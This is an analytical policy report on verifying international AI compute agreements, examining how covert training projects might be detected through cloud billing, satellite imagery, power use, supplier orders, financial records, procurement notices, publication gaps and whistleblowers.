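The ratings are Rahman's judgement, not measured success rates, and Rahman works at the institute that produced the draft treaty. The high rating for registries depends on location checks, which most chips can't yet support. The low rating for traffic monitoring is plausible, because these training methods are designed to need little traffic. In Douillard's comparison, based on simulated runs over eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits a second, while conventional training needed 198. Most internet traffic is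 also encrypted, so an observer would see how much data moved but not what it was.

Inspectors might not stop a split project by closing one of its sites. With older methods, losing one site could stop the whole training run, but Decoupled DiLoCo lets the other sites carry on and updates the missing one when it returns. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent breakdowns, dividing the chips into eight groups kept 88% of the computing time productive, against 58% for a single group. Google DeepMind designed the method to cope with hardware failures, but a site closed by inspectors would affect the run in much the same way.

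Closing one site would therefore achieve little by itself, but its equipment and files might reveal the others. Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation. They would need leads to several sites before the first visit, and sellers' records of deliveries to the same buyer could supply some of those leads.

### Renting chips in another country

A project that rents computing power may cause no irregularities in trade records. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They reportedly planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models back to China.

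Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It said the law did not control servers with AI chips and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions. It also said that circumventing export controls was illegal, and offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods they control. The story comes from a press report, which the ministry had not confirmed at the time. The report describes what the engineers planned but not what they achieved.

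If the report is right, the customs papers for the servers and a chip ledger could both have been completely accurate, and the training data crossed the border as luggage. The best remaining evidence would be in the data centre's files, such as the rental contract, bills and visitor list.

The same problem could arise with a decentralised project. Under the draft treaty, Covenant-72B's participants would probably have had to register, because each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100e. If all of them had registered, no chips would have been missing, and an auditor would have learned about the joint project only by asking the owners what their chips were doing.

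Cloud companies already keep much of the information an auditor would want. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, their billing and service records cover the type of chip, the hours used, how the chips were connected, and the power and network capacity used. The companies collect this data to charge customers, improve their services and detect fraud, so an agreement could use the records without requiring new hardware. They do not cover chips that a project owns and runs itself.

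Billing records are most useful when the provider knows who is really paying. Know-your-customer checks would require the provider to confirm a customer's identity, true owners, key staff and stated purpose. An American executive order of October 2023 called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. A Malaysian provider with good checks could have told an auditor that its customer was Chinese, even though the servers had never left Malaysia.

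A provider may also be able to tell what kind of work a customer is doing without reading the customer's data. In cooperative tests, software using signals such as power use, network traffic and memory activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Its accuracy falls when a job is spread over several providers, and researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. It also could not distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, so an auditor would still have to compare its results with the customer's declaration.

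### When a customer uses several providers

Kryś and colleagues define compute structuring as dividing a training run into smaller jobs that run at the same time with different cloud providers. The name comes from banking, where structuring means breaking a large payment into smaller ones to stay below a reporting limit. Methods such as DiLoCo make compute structuring more practical because the jobs need to exchange data far less often.

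Suppose an agreement sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations. One H100 would take about 278,000 hours to reach that limit at the speed assumed earlier. A customer rents 60,000 chip-hours from each of five providers.

| | H100-hours | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by each provider | 60,000 | 22% |
| All five together | 300,000 | 108% |

If each provider had to report customers who reached half the limit, none of the five would report this customer. All their records would be accurate, and the violation would appear only in the combined total. An auditor who could inspect only one company's files would also miss it.

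*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when it reached set fractions of a limit. They would not have to look at the customer's data or code. To catch a customer who splits a project among providers to stay under the limit, they would also have to send those totals to someone who could add them up, such as an audit authority, which could do so without showing one provider's customer list to another.

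Adding up the hours works only if the authority knows that the five accounts belong to the same customer. If five subsidiaries opened them, the authority would need to know who owned each subsidiary. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the amount of data each set of chips sends and receives, and the internet addresses it communicates with, might also show that the jobs are linked, though they think this would be difficult unless providers share information. They judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

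A total above the limit would not prove a violation, because many companies use several cloud providers to get a better price or guard against breakdowns. They may also use the hours for separate small projects or for running finished models for customers. The total would still give the authority grounds to ask for an explanation and compare it with the providers' records of when the chips were in use. But if one of the five providers were in a country outside the agreement, the authority would see only 240,000 hours, or 86% of the limit.

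## What do buildings, power and suppliers give away?

A covert project that owns its chips has to house them. The chips need power and cooling, and much of the equipment for both stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. An auditor could therefore start with buildings that might hold a cluster and work back to the chips.

### What outsiders can see

The best public example of this work is the catalogue of AI data centres that Epoch AI launched in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

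Analysts usually need a tip before they can find a site. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says images are better for following known sites than for finding new ones, because even a huge data centre may look too ordinary to notice. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also started from commercial lists and used images to confirm the addresses. It notes that images can be out of date and may not show new sites.

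Images are a good way to check an owner's claims. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judges that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August, unless Khazna meant something else in its announcement. In Memphis, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, which had been offered permits for 15. The company removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

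An ordinary photograph can also hint at whether a site is running. Epoch AI judged that a Huawei building in Inner Mongolia was operating in August 2026 partly because some of its cooling fans had left coloured smears in the image, a sign that they were turning. Thermal images measure heat directly. The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across, which is probably enough to tell a warm data hall from a cold one. SatVu, which operates the satellite, advertises such images in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* as a way to confirm that a site is working as agreed, but they cannot show what kind of computing produced the heat.

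Permits add details that images lack. In the United States, a data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. It may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Many other countries publish much less.

Grid records can reveal a project before anyone builds it, but American utilities have no public list of data centres waiting for a connection, according to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Cleanview adds that developers often hide behind holding companies. Meta, for example, used one called Wildcat LLC.

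| Evidence | What an auditor could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | Size, cooling, generators, building progress | Cannot see the chips |
| Thermal image | Whether the site is running | Other industries also produce heat |
| Building or air permit | Planned power, layout, sometimes the owner | Plans change, and many permits are not public |
| Grid connection and electricity bills | Maximum and actual power use | Utilities must cooperate, and some sites generate their own power |
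| Transformer and cooling orders | Planned capacity, delivery address | Factories and hospitals buy the same equipment |
| Network equipment orders | Whether someone is linking many fast servers | Ordinary data centres buy some of it too |

### What suppliers know

Construction firms and equipment makers know about a data centre long before it opens, and some disclose it voluntarily. Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, published the site's power capacity and number of AI chips in a company report. An audit authority with access to private order books would not have to wait for such announcements.

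Orders for electrical equipment would be most useful for finding large sites. A data centre drawing 120 megawatts (MW) needs large high-voltage transformers, which manufacturers usually build to order for a named customer. A 6 MW site could manage with three ordinary 2.5 MW transformers, an order that would not look unusual. Its cooling equipment would not stand out either, since a few chillers could be for a hotel.

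Network equipment is more distinctive. H100 servers commonly come with a 400-gigabit network connection for every chip, so a cluster of 5,000 chips needs about 5,000 of them, plus the switches to join them. An ordinary web server needs far less network capacity. An auditor could reasonably ask why a property company had ordered thousands of these connections. We can only guess how well this would work, because public investigators have relied mostly on images, permits and company statements.

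### From cooling fans to a number of chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity from its power, and often estimates its power from its cooling equipment. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model uses the size and number of the fans to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. An estimate based on the water flow stated in a permit is almost exactly the same.

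The rest of the calculation works like this for an invented building with 210 MW of cooling and Nvidia-style chips:

1. Divide the cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from lighting and power equipment, here 1.1. This leaves 191 MW for the computers, which analysts call IT power.
2. Work out the IT power needed per chip. If the chip itself uses 1 kilowatt, Epoch AI's standard factor of 1.74 adds the rest of the server and the network, for a total of 1.74 kilowatts.
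3. Divide the first figure by the second to get about 110,000 chips.
4. Multiply by the speed of each chip. If one is as fast as 2.5 H100s, the building holds about 274,000 H100e.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. For this building, that means a range of 78,000 to 154,000 chips. If the owner declared 100,000 chips and secretly installed 20,000 more, both the declared and true totals would fall within that range, so images could not reveal the extra chips.

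An analyst who misidentifies the equipment can make larger errors. Epoch AI's model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the mistake because the result was absurd for a building of that size. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious outdoor fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

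Other evidence can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates, which ran from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a building holds, it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. An auditor who doesn't know a building's owner would need sellers' records to do this.

### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map?

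Open data used to be much less complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on over 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, using automated web searches, company announcements and existing lists. It estimated that these systems made up only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The dataset covered well-known projects better, including about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's database.

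Such a dataset depends heavily on what owners choose to announce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented images and permits as a way to check capacity independently. The hub began with 13 American sites. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It now lists 99 sites, and Epoch AI put its share of that computing power at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%.

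Better methods explain part of this improvement, but the concentration of AI computing in giant sites probably explains some of it too. The five largest sites in the catalogue together have about 4.9 million H100e, equal to roughly a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025. An analyst can therefore raise the coverage figure quickly by finding a few such sites, without getting any better at finding small ones.

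The catalogue also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Even if the catalogue covers 79% of the total, the top of the interval, the missing 21% would amount to more than 4 million H100e. Nearly all of that is presumably lawful, but a covert cluster would be in the same unmapped part.

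### Where power stops giving a site away

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips first, partly because of this problem. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is 1.2 kW per chip. The table uses the same per-chip figure for other clusters and includes Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on the clusters' cooling and on similar sites.

| H100s | Power | Cooling | What else uses as much power |
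|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 MW | Small units beside a 12-metre container | Millions of American businesses |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, thousands of data centres |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, several hundred data centres |
| 100,000 | 120 MW | Many large units | Very large data centres, some heavy industry |

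Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, partly because cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make financial sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW cluster can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, where a row of cooling towers would look odd because only 3% of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have any. A 1 MW cluster can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket.

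The limit comes from a single test, in which a program written by the researcher Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the owners in the test were not trying to hide their sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think it could be impossible to rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if its owner were determined to conceal it.

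A site with 5,000 H100s falls below the 10 MW limit. At the speed assumed earlier, it could reach the draft treaty's threshold for banned training in 2.3 days. Seventeen chips, enough to require registration under that treaty, would draw about 20 kilowatts, less than twenty American homes use. An auditor therefore could not rely on power records to enforce the registration rule, though the records could help find a very large violation.

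As chips improve, more computing power fits below the same limit. These calculations use published figures for three sites. Where a figure leaves out cooling and other overheads, the calculations add 30% to IT power, in line with the average across Epoch AI's catalogue.

| Site | Power per H100e | Largest cluster under 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, with H100 and H200 chips | 1.5 kW | 6,700 H100e |
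| Colossus 2, with newer chips | 1.1 kW | 9,100 H100e |
| Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 2.7 kW | 3,700 H100e |

The figures for Colossus come from Pilz and colleagues, those for Colossus 2 from Epoch AI, and those for the Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. They are rough, but the last two rows differ enough to matter. Chinese-made chips seem to need about two and a half times as much power for the same work. A project that used them would be harder to find through customs files and easier to find from its electricity use. The opposite would be true of a project that used smuggled Nvidia chips.

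Pilz and colleagues found that computing per watt in the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. Scher and Thiergart use a faster rate for chips, a factor of 1.6 a year. At these rates, the largest cluster under a fixed 10 MW limit would grow from 9,100 H100e to between 22,000 and 37,000 after three more years. Each H100e would also achieve more, because training methods are improving. A developer could also keep each site under the limit by splitting a project across several sites.

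### Most large power users are something else

Above the limit, the auditor would struggle because too many innocent sites look similar. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres drawing more than 10 MW at around 500 worldwide, with a likely range of 335 to 1,325. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this is probably an undercount, since it misses Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves.

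In 2023, China had 633 large and very large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres, its term for facilities built for AI, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Inspectors who visited every large data centre would have found AI clusters in only a minority of them, unless many owners were running AI clusters in secret.

Cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories all draw a steady load day and night, as AI data centres do. An auditor can rule out a smelter quite easily from images, but a cryptocurrency mine is harder to rule out because it is also a building full of hot computers. The American government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, or about 75 MW each on average.

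An inspector could not freely enter a data centre that runs classified networks to look for AI chips. From outside, a secret military data centre drawing 20 MW for ordinary computing might look much like one with 17,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend that governments keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities. A state that ignored this advice before signing an agreement could cite a real security interest in keeping inspectors out.

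Because a large power load has so many possible explanations, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their main methods, which include devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers. That seems right for an agreement with low thresholds, but an auditor could rely much more on images if the agreement covered only sites of 100,000 chips.

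### Using trade records to choose where to look

A search of satellite images usually needs a tip about where to look, and trade records can provide one. If a seller's ledger shows that 5,000 chips went to a company that no longer has them, the auditor can look at the buildings that company owns or rents, then at those of its subsidiaries and customers. Orders for network switches and transformers placed under a different buyer's name may lead to the same address.

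Suppose a country has 600 sites drawing more than 10 MW, and their owners declare 60 of them as AI data centres. One of the other 540 holds a secret cluster. Sales and supplier records link 40 of the 540 to suspicious purchases, and there is a 50% chance that the secret site is one of those 40.

| Where inspectors go | Sites | Chance of finding the cluster | Chance per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites linked to purchases | 40 | 50% | 1.25% |
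| All other undeclared sites | 500 | 50% | 0.1% |

These figures are invented, but they show why even mediocre records could help. Inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding the cluster after about 7% of the visits. If they found nothing, they would still have 500 places to check, so the records would be much more useful for deciding where to start than for clearing a country of suspicion.

The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies use a similar combination of satellite images, infrared sensing and chip accounting, along with intercepted communications and human sources. Each can catch some of what the others miss. For example, satellite images could locate a cluster of domestically made chips that never passed through customs, while a sales ledger could lead to a site too small to stand out in those images.

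An auditor could also use electricity records to check what a buyer says about its chips. The 2,107 servers that the manufacturer's team counted in the Super Micro case would have drawn about 20 MW if each had held eight working H100s. If the buyer had claimed to be running them, one month's electricity bill could have exposed the dummies. Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained GPUs would need about 60 MW if they were all in use, even if each drew only the 1.2 kilowatts an H100 needs. They would use almost nothing in warehouses, where Nvidia says it found the missing hardware. If the auditor didn't find the extra 60 MW at Megaspeed's known sites, they would still have to open the crates, because the chips could be running somewhere else.

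## What do money, purchasing and research links reveal?

A chip sold within one country never passes through customs, and a small data centre may look like any other building. But someone still has to order and pay for the hardware, and recruit people who can use it. An auditor could look for evidence of this in bank files, company registers, purchasing contracts and scientific journals.

### Following the money

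| Record | What it contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payer, recipient, amount, date | Banks |
| Letter of credit | Price, goods, route, deadline | The buyer's and seller's banks |
| Cargo insurance | Value, route | Insurers, brokers |
| Property insurance | Value of the equipment, address | Insurers, brokers |
| Company register | Directors, address, sometimes former names and accounts | Governments |
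| Beneficial ownership register | The people who ultimately own or control a company | Governments |

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller produces agreed documents, such as a bill of lading. It would help an auditor by recording the price and the route in one file. Property insurance could be a good check on a declared inventory, since an owner who insures a $50 million cluster for $5 million would lose $45 million if it burned down. A government could avoid both records by paying in advance and bearing the risk of fire itself.

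Governments already rely on banks to look for suspicious payments, mainly to catch money laundering, or disguising money that comes from crime. American banks report cash transactions above $10,000 to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, along with any transaction that looks suspicious, usually because it doesn't fit what they know about the customer. Financial institutions filed 20.5 million cash reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Investigators can search the reports, and FinCEN (2026) publishes advisories on what banks should look for.

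An equivalent for AI hardware would put similar duties on chip sellers, cloud companies and their banks. They would report every purchase above a set amount of computing power, and smaller purchases that looked odd. The smuggling cases suggest some warning signs:

- The buyer's business has nothing to do with computing, like the Florida property company that bought AI chips.
- The money comes from an unlikely payer, such as the two Malaysian shipping companies in the Earthmade case.
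- The buyer has too little revenue, floor space or power for its order.
- The buyer changed hands shortly before the purchase, as Megaspeed did before Nvidia reviewed it.
- Several companies with one owner each order slightly less than the reporting limit.

FATF (2025), the international body that sets standards against money laundering, also lists as a warning sign an internet address that doesn't match the customer's stated location. Cloud companies could easily check for this.

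The reporting limit should be in H100e, not dollars. The American limit for reporting cash transactions has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) notes that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to $72,880 in 2023 and removed at least 90% of the reports each year. A fixed dollar limit on AI hardware, by contrast, would become too loose, because buyers could get more computing power without anyone filing a report as prices fell.

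The number of reports should be manageable. If customers had bought the world's entire stock of about 20 million H100e in lots of 16, sellers would have filed 1.25 million reports over all the years in which those chips were sold. American institutions filed about four times as many suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024 alone. Resales would add to the total, but most chips sell in far larger lots, which would reduce it.

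### How often does financial monitoring work?

In the United States, bank reports seem to help investigators more with cases they have already opened than with finding new ones. Only 11.7% of investigations by the US tax authority began with a suspicious activity report, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises the system. But the authority's criminal investigators used bank reports in nearly every financial crime case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). An investigator may open a case after a tip, for example, and then search the reports for accounts and associates. Financial data on AI hardware would probably also help more with investigating a suspected project than with finding an unknown one.

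Law enforcement accessed about 9 million, or 5.4%, of the roughly 167 million cash reports that banks filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Agencies also usually don't record whether suspicious activity reports helped them, according to MeriTalk's account of another GAO review. None of these figures is a detection rate, because nobody knows how much laundering the banks miss.

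UN sanctions that require countries to block money for banned weapons programmes are a closer precedent. FATF found that only 16% of the countries it and its partner bodies had assessed were applying these sanctions with high or substantial effectiveness. This figure doesn't measure the share of payments blocked, but it suggests that many members of an AI agreement would monitor payments poorly.

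States can also get money outside the banking system. FATF reports that North Korea stole $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That would buy about 48,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices, if a seller accepted cryptocurrency.

False alarms would be common too. Suppose 10,000 companies buy AI chips and five are fronts for covert projects. If a monitoring system flags four of the fronts and 2% of the honest buyers, about 200 of the 204 flagged companies will be honest.

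| | Buyers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fronts for covert projects | 5 | 4 |
| Honest buyers | 9,995 | 200 |

Only about one in fifty flagged buyers is a front. An authority could not reasonably accuse any of them on this evidence, but it could feasibly ask all 204 flagged companies where their servers are. The 80% success rate is optimistic, because a government would try to make its front look like an ordinary company.

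### When the chips never cross a border

Payment records show company names, but an auditor also needs to know who ultimately owns or controls the companies. These beneficial owners may control a company through several others. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists hiding beneficial owners as one of the four main methods of evading sanctions on weapons programmes.

The United States began collecting this information for a central register, but a rule in March 2025 exempted about 99% of the entities that would have had to report. GAO reports that six federal agencies tested the register, but their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026, and three of the six left the test. FinCEN attributed the decline to lawsuits, programme changes and the new rule. An international auditor could hardly rely on the register, since American agencies had largely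 stopped using it.

Journalists have had to piece together ownership from other records. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners. According to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, C4ADS analyzed dozens of corporate filings and court records for the investigation.

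One of the two is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose and a unit of Shenzhen's Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings. As a preferred partner, it has access to Nvidia's high-end chips. Faisal reports that Nvidia classes its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its public filings. A sale from one Californian company to another needs no export declaration, so a customs auditor would have had nothing to examine.

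*Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a deal that a bank might also have questioned. RiCloud agreed to lease $120 million of Nvidia-powered servers to a Taiwanese whisky company that made a profit of $609,000 last year. The deal is worth almost 200 times that profit. The whisky company may have found investors for a new business, so the mismatch proves nothing. An auditor could still ask who would use the servers and who was paying for them.

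The other company, Aivres, is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology company on the American trade blacklist. Aivres dropped Inspur's name after the blacklisting in March 2023, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), a report in a Russian newspaper. A seller who checked customers only against the names on the blacklist would miss Aivres, but could find the connection in minutes in a company register that listed former names. Kommersant also reports that Aivres exported about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and that the buyers included Megaspeed. Those exports left trade records, but the records would have looked like sales by an American company to Malaysian ones.

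None of this shows that RiCloud or Yuxing broke the law. Kommersant notes that American authorities have not accused either company of a violation, and that Aivres itself is not on the blacklist. Ownership shows who could control the chips but not who uses them. Knowing the owner would help an auditor more if an agreement required each member to declare chips that its companies controlled abroad. RiCloud's servers in California might then belong in China's declaration as well as America's.

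A supplier may notice a problem before any outsider does. Deutscher reports that the server maker 2CRSi received a grand jury subpoena about a client that, in the company's words, "we ourselves had reported to the authorities". The company's report was much like a bank's suspicious activity report, except that 2CRSi knew what its customer was ordering.

Money trails can also support a prosecution that began some other way. Prosecutors charged the four defendants in the Florida property company case with money laundering as well as export offences, according to CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S*.

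### What public buyers reveal

Private companies rarely publish their purchasing contracts, but public institutions often advertise what they want to buy and announce who won the contract. These notices can reveal the chip model, the price and the purpose.

C4ADS (2024) carried out the largest search for AI chips in public procurement documents. Its review of more than 100,000 documents supported an August 2024 investigation by *The New York Times* and identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese entities that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since the controls of October 2022. Some were on the American blacklist for supporting China's military modernisation, and others were large universities or research laboratories. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's findings, the chips were for purposes that included research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters.

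C4ADS also used trade records to look for the suppliers. It found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips, and that had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. A contract and a matching shipping record are much stronger evidence together than either is alone.

The documents probably covered only a small part of the trade. The Decoder reports that journalists learned from a trader about a single shipment of more than 2,000 advanced chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to mainland China. The trader showed them evidence of the deal.

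Procurement notices may describe purchases that never took place. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* compares Nvidia's directory of Chinese partners with government procurement records, and warns that an award notice names the winning bidder but does not show that the goods arrived. To confirm a purchase, an auditor would need a delivery receipt, a payment record or an inspection of the machine.

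Some buyers have so far kept publishing their purchase records even though they know that foreigners read them. C4ADS found the university purchases described earlier in contracts dated up to January 2026, 17 months after the *Times* investigation. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (June 2026) reported that an analysis of six years of procurement records suggested China's military had openly sought restricted American technology.

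This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what would happen under a treaty. These buyers, like the exporters who write "H100" on customs forms, are not admitting to breaking their own country's law. A laboratory running a covert project would have a much stronger reason to keep its tenders secret. Researchers also can't count the buyers who have already stopped publishing tenders, so the contracts they still find may come from the least cautious buyers.

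An auditor should save copies of procurement notices before an agreement takes effect and watch for changes afterwards. If an institute had advertised for servers 30 times a year and then stopped while its staff and budget grew, the missing tenders would be a lead.

### When researchers stop publishing

The classic example of detecting a secret project from missing publications comes from the Second World War. The Soviet nuclear physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret nuclear project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. This account comes from a New York Review of Books review of *Stalin and the Bomb* by the historian David Holloway.

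The silence stood out because the field had been so open. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a group of physicists tried to restrict knowledge of chain reactions in the spring of 1939. But that October Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in England, published a paper on calculating critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that two Soviet physicists relied on this paper for their own calculations.

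There is only weak evidence that Flyorov's letter started the Soviet bomb project, though popular accounts often credit it. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. In October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote, Soviet intelligence obtained a British report showing that a bomb was feasible. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, after also receiving intelligence about German work.

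People remember Flyorov's guess because it was right, but the same inference could easily have gone wrong if applied to Soviet journals. Nuclear research in the Soviet Union largely stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work, and some finished calculations on chain reactions went unpublished. An American who noticed the lack of Soviet papers in early 1942 and reasoned as Flyorov did would have inferred a secret bomb project that did not yet exist.

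A drop in published research is weaker evidence of a hidden project in AI today because companies already withhold so much. For example, outsiders have to estimate how much computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and GPT-5. If OpenAI published even less next year, an auditor could not tell whether it was hiding a project or keeping ordinary commercial secrets.

A sudden stop in publishing by active researchers is more informative. If a researcher averages two papers a year at random times, the chance of a year with none is about 14%. If ten such researchers work independently, the chance that all ten publish nothing in the same year is about one in 500 million. If that happened, something would almost certainly have changed, but they might all have joined a company that doesn't let them publish.

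Other records could help explain the change. An auditor could map who has written papers together and look for a group that stopped publishing at about the same time. Several of them may appear in the staff directory of a declared laboratory, which would be reassuring. But if they have also stopped attending conferences, and their institute is advertising for engineers to run large clusters it hasn't declared, the auditor has a reason to visit.

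Old papers are hard to conceal, since libraries and other researchers keep copies, but the ties they show may be out of date. A civilian scientist who wrote one paper with a military institute ten years ago may have no connection with it now. A government could also staff a project with people who have never published, and it could avoid job advertisements by transferring staff from its existing secret programmes.

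### People who might report a project

The people who work on a project already know many of the facts that an auditor would try to infer from records. A whistleblower could provide the address, the number of chips and the purpose of the work in one conversation. Larger projects have more potential whistleblowers, and so do scattered ones, as Rahman argues.

The table gives the chance that at least one person reports a project within a year, if each decides independently.

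| People who know enough to report it | Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so | Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% |

These chances are invented, but they show that fear can affect the risk of a leak as much as the number of people involved. A project with 10,000 frightened people may be no more likely to leak than one with 100 people who feel safer about talking.

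More tips from insiders could help export enforcement. Lawfare reports that Huawei's purchases of chips from TSMC were discovered only after TechInsights, an outside research firm, found that a Huawei chip appeared to come from TSMC's factories. TSMC then told American authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China. An employee who suspected the customer's real identity might have reported it much earlier.

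The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill before the US Congress, would pay people to do this. Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Someone whose original information leads to fines would receive 10 to 30% of the money collected.
- The Commerce Department's export control bureau would run a secure public website for reports.
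- A credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days.
- The law would promise confidentiality and protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). It was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April.

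The bill is modelled on a whistleblower scheme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In its *Issue Brief*, IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, credits the scheme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. That record is promising for reports about established companies, which have money to pay a fine. But an employee who reported a shell company might receive no reward if the company had spent its money before the government could collect.

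The 60-day limit would also be too long for some violations of an AI agreement. At the speeds assumed earlier, a thousand H100s could need less than twelve days to finish a training run that the draft treaty would ban. An audit authority would need staff who could act on a credible report within hours.

A state will not fine itself for running a covert project, so an international authority would need another source of money to reward whistleblowers. It would also have to offer them a way to leave the country, preferably with their families. Even then, few people might take the risk.

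The Soviet bomb project shows how large a secret project can get under those conditions. According to official figures, it involved more than 600,000 people in 1951. About 300,000 of them mined or prospected for uranium and over 200,000 worked on construction, so most would have known little about the weapon itself. Kurchatov, the scientist in charge, could not tell colleagues when his ideas came from espionage, and many assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the United States had very little information about the project's progress in the late 1940s. It detected the first Soviet test, in August 1949, with a long-range detection system that was barely ready in time.

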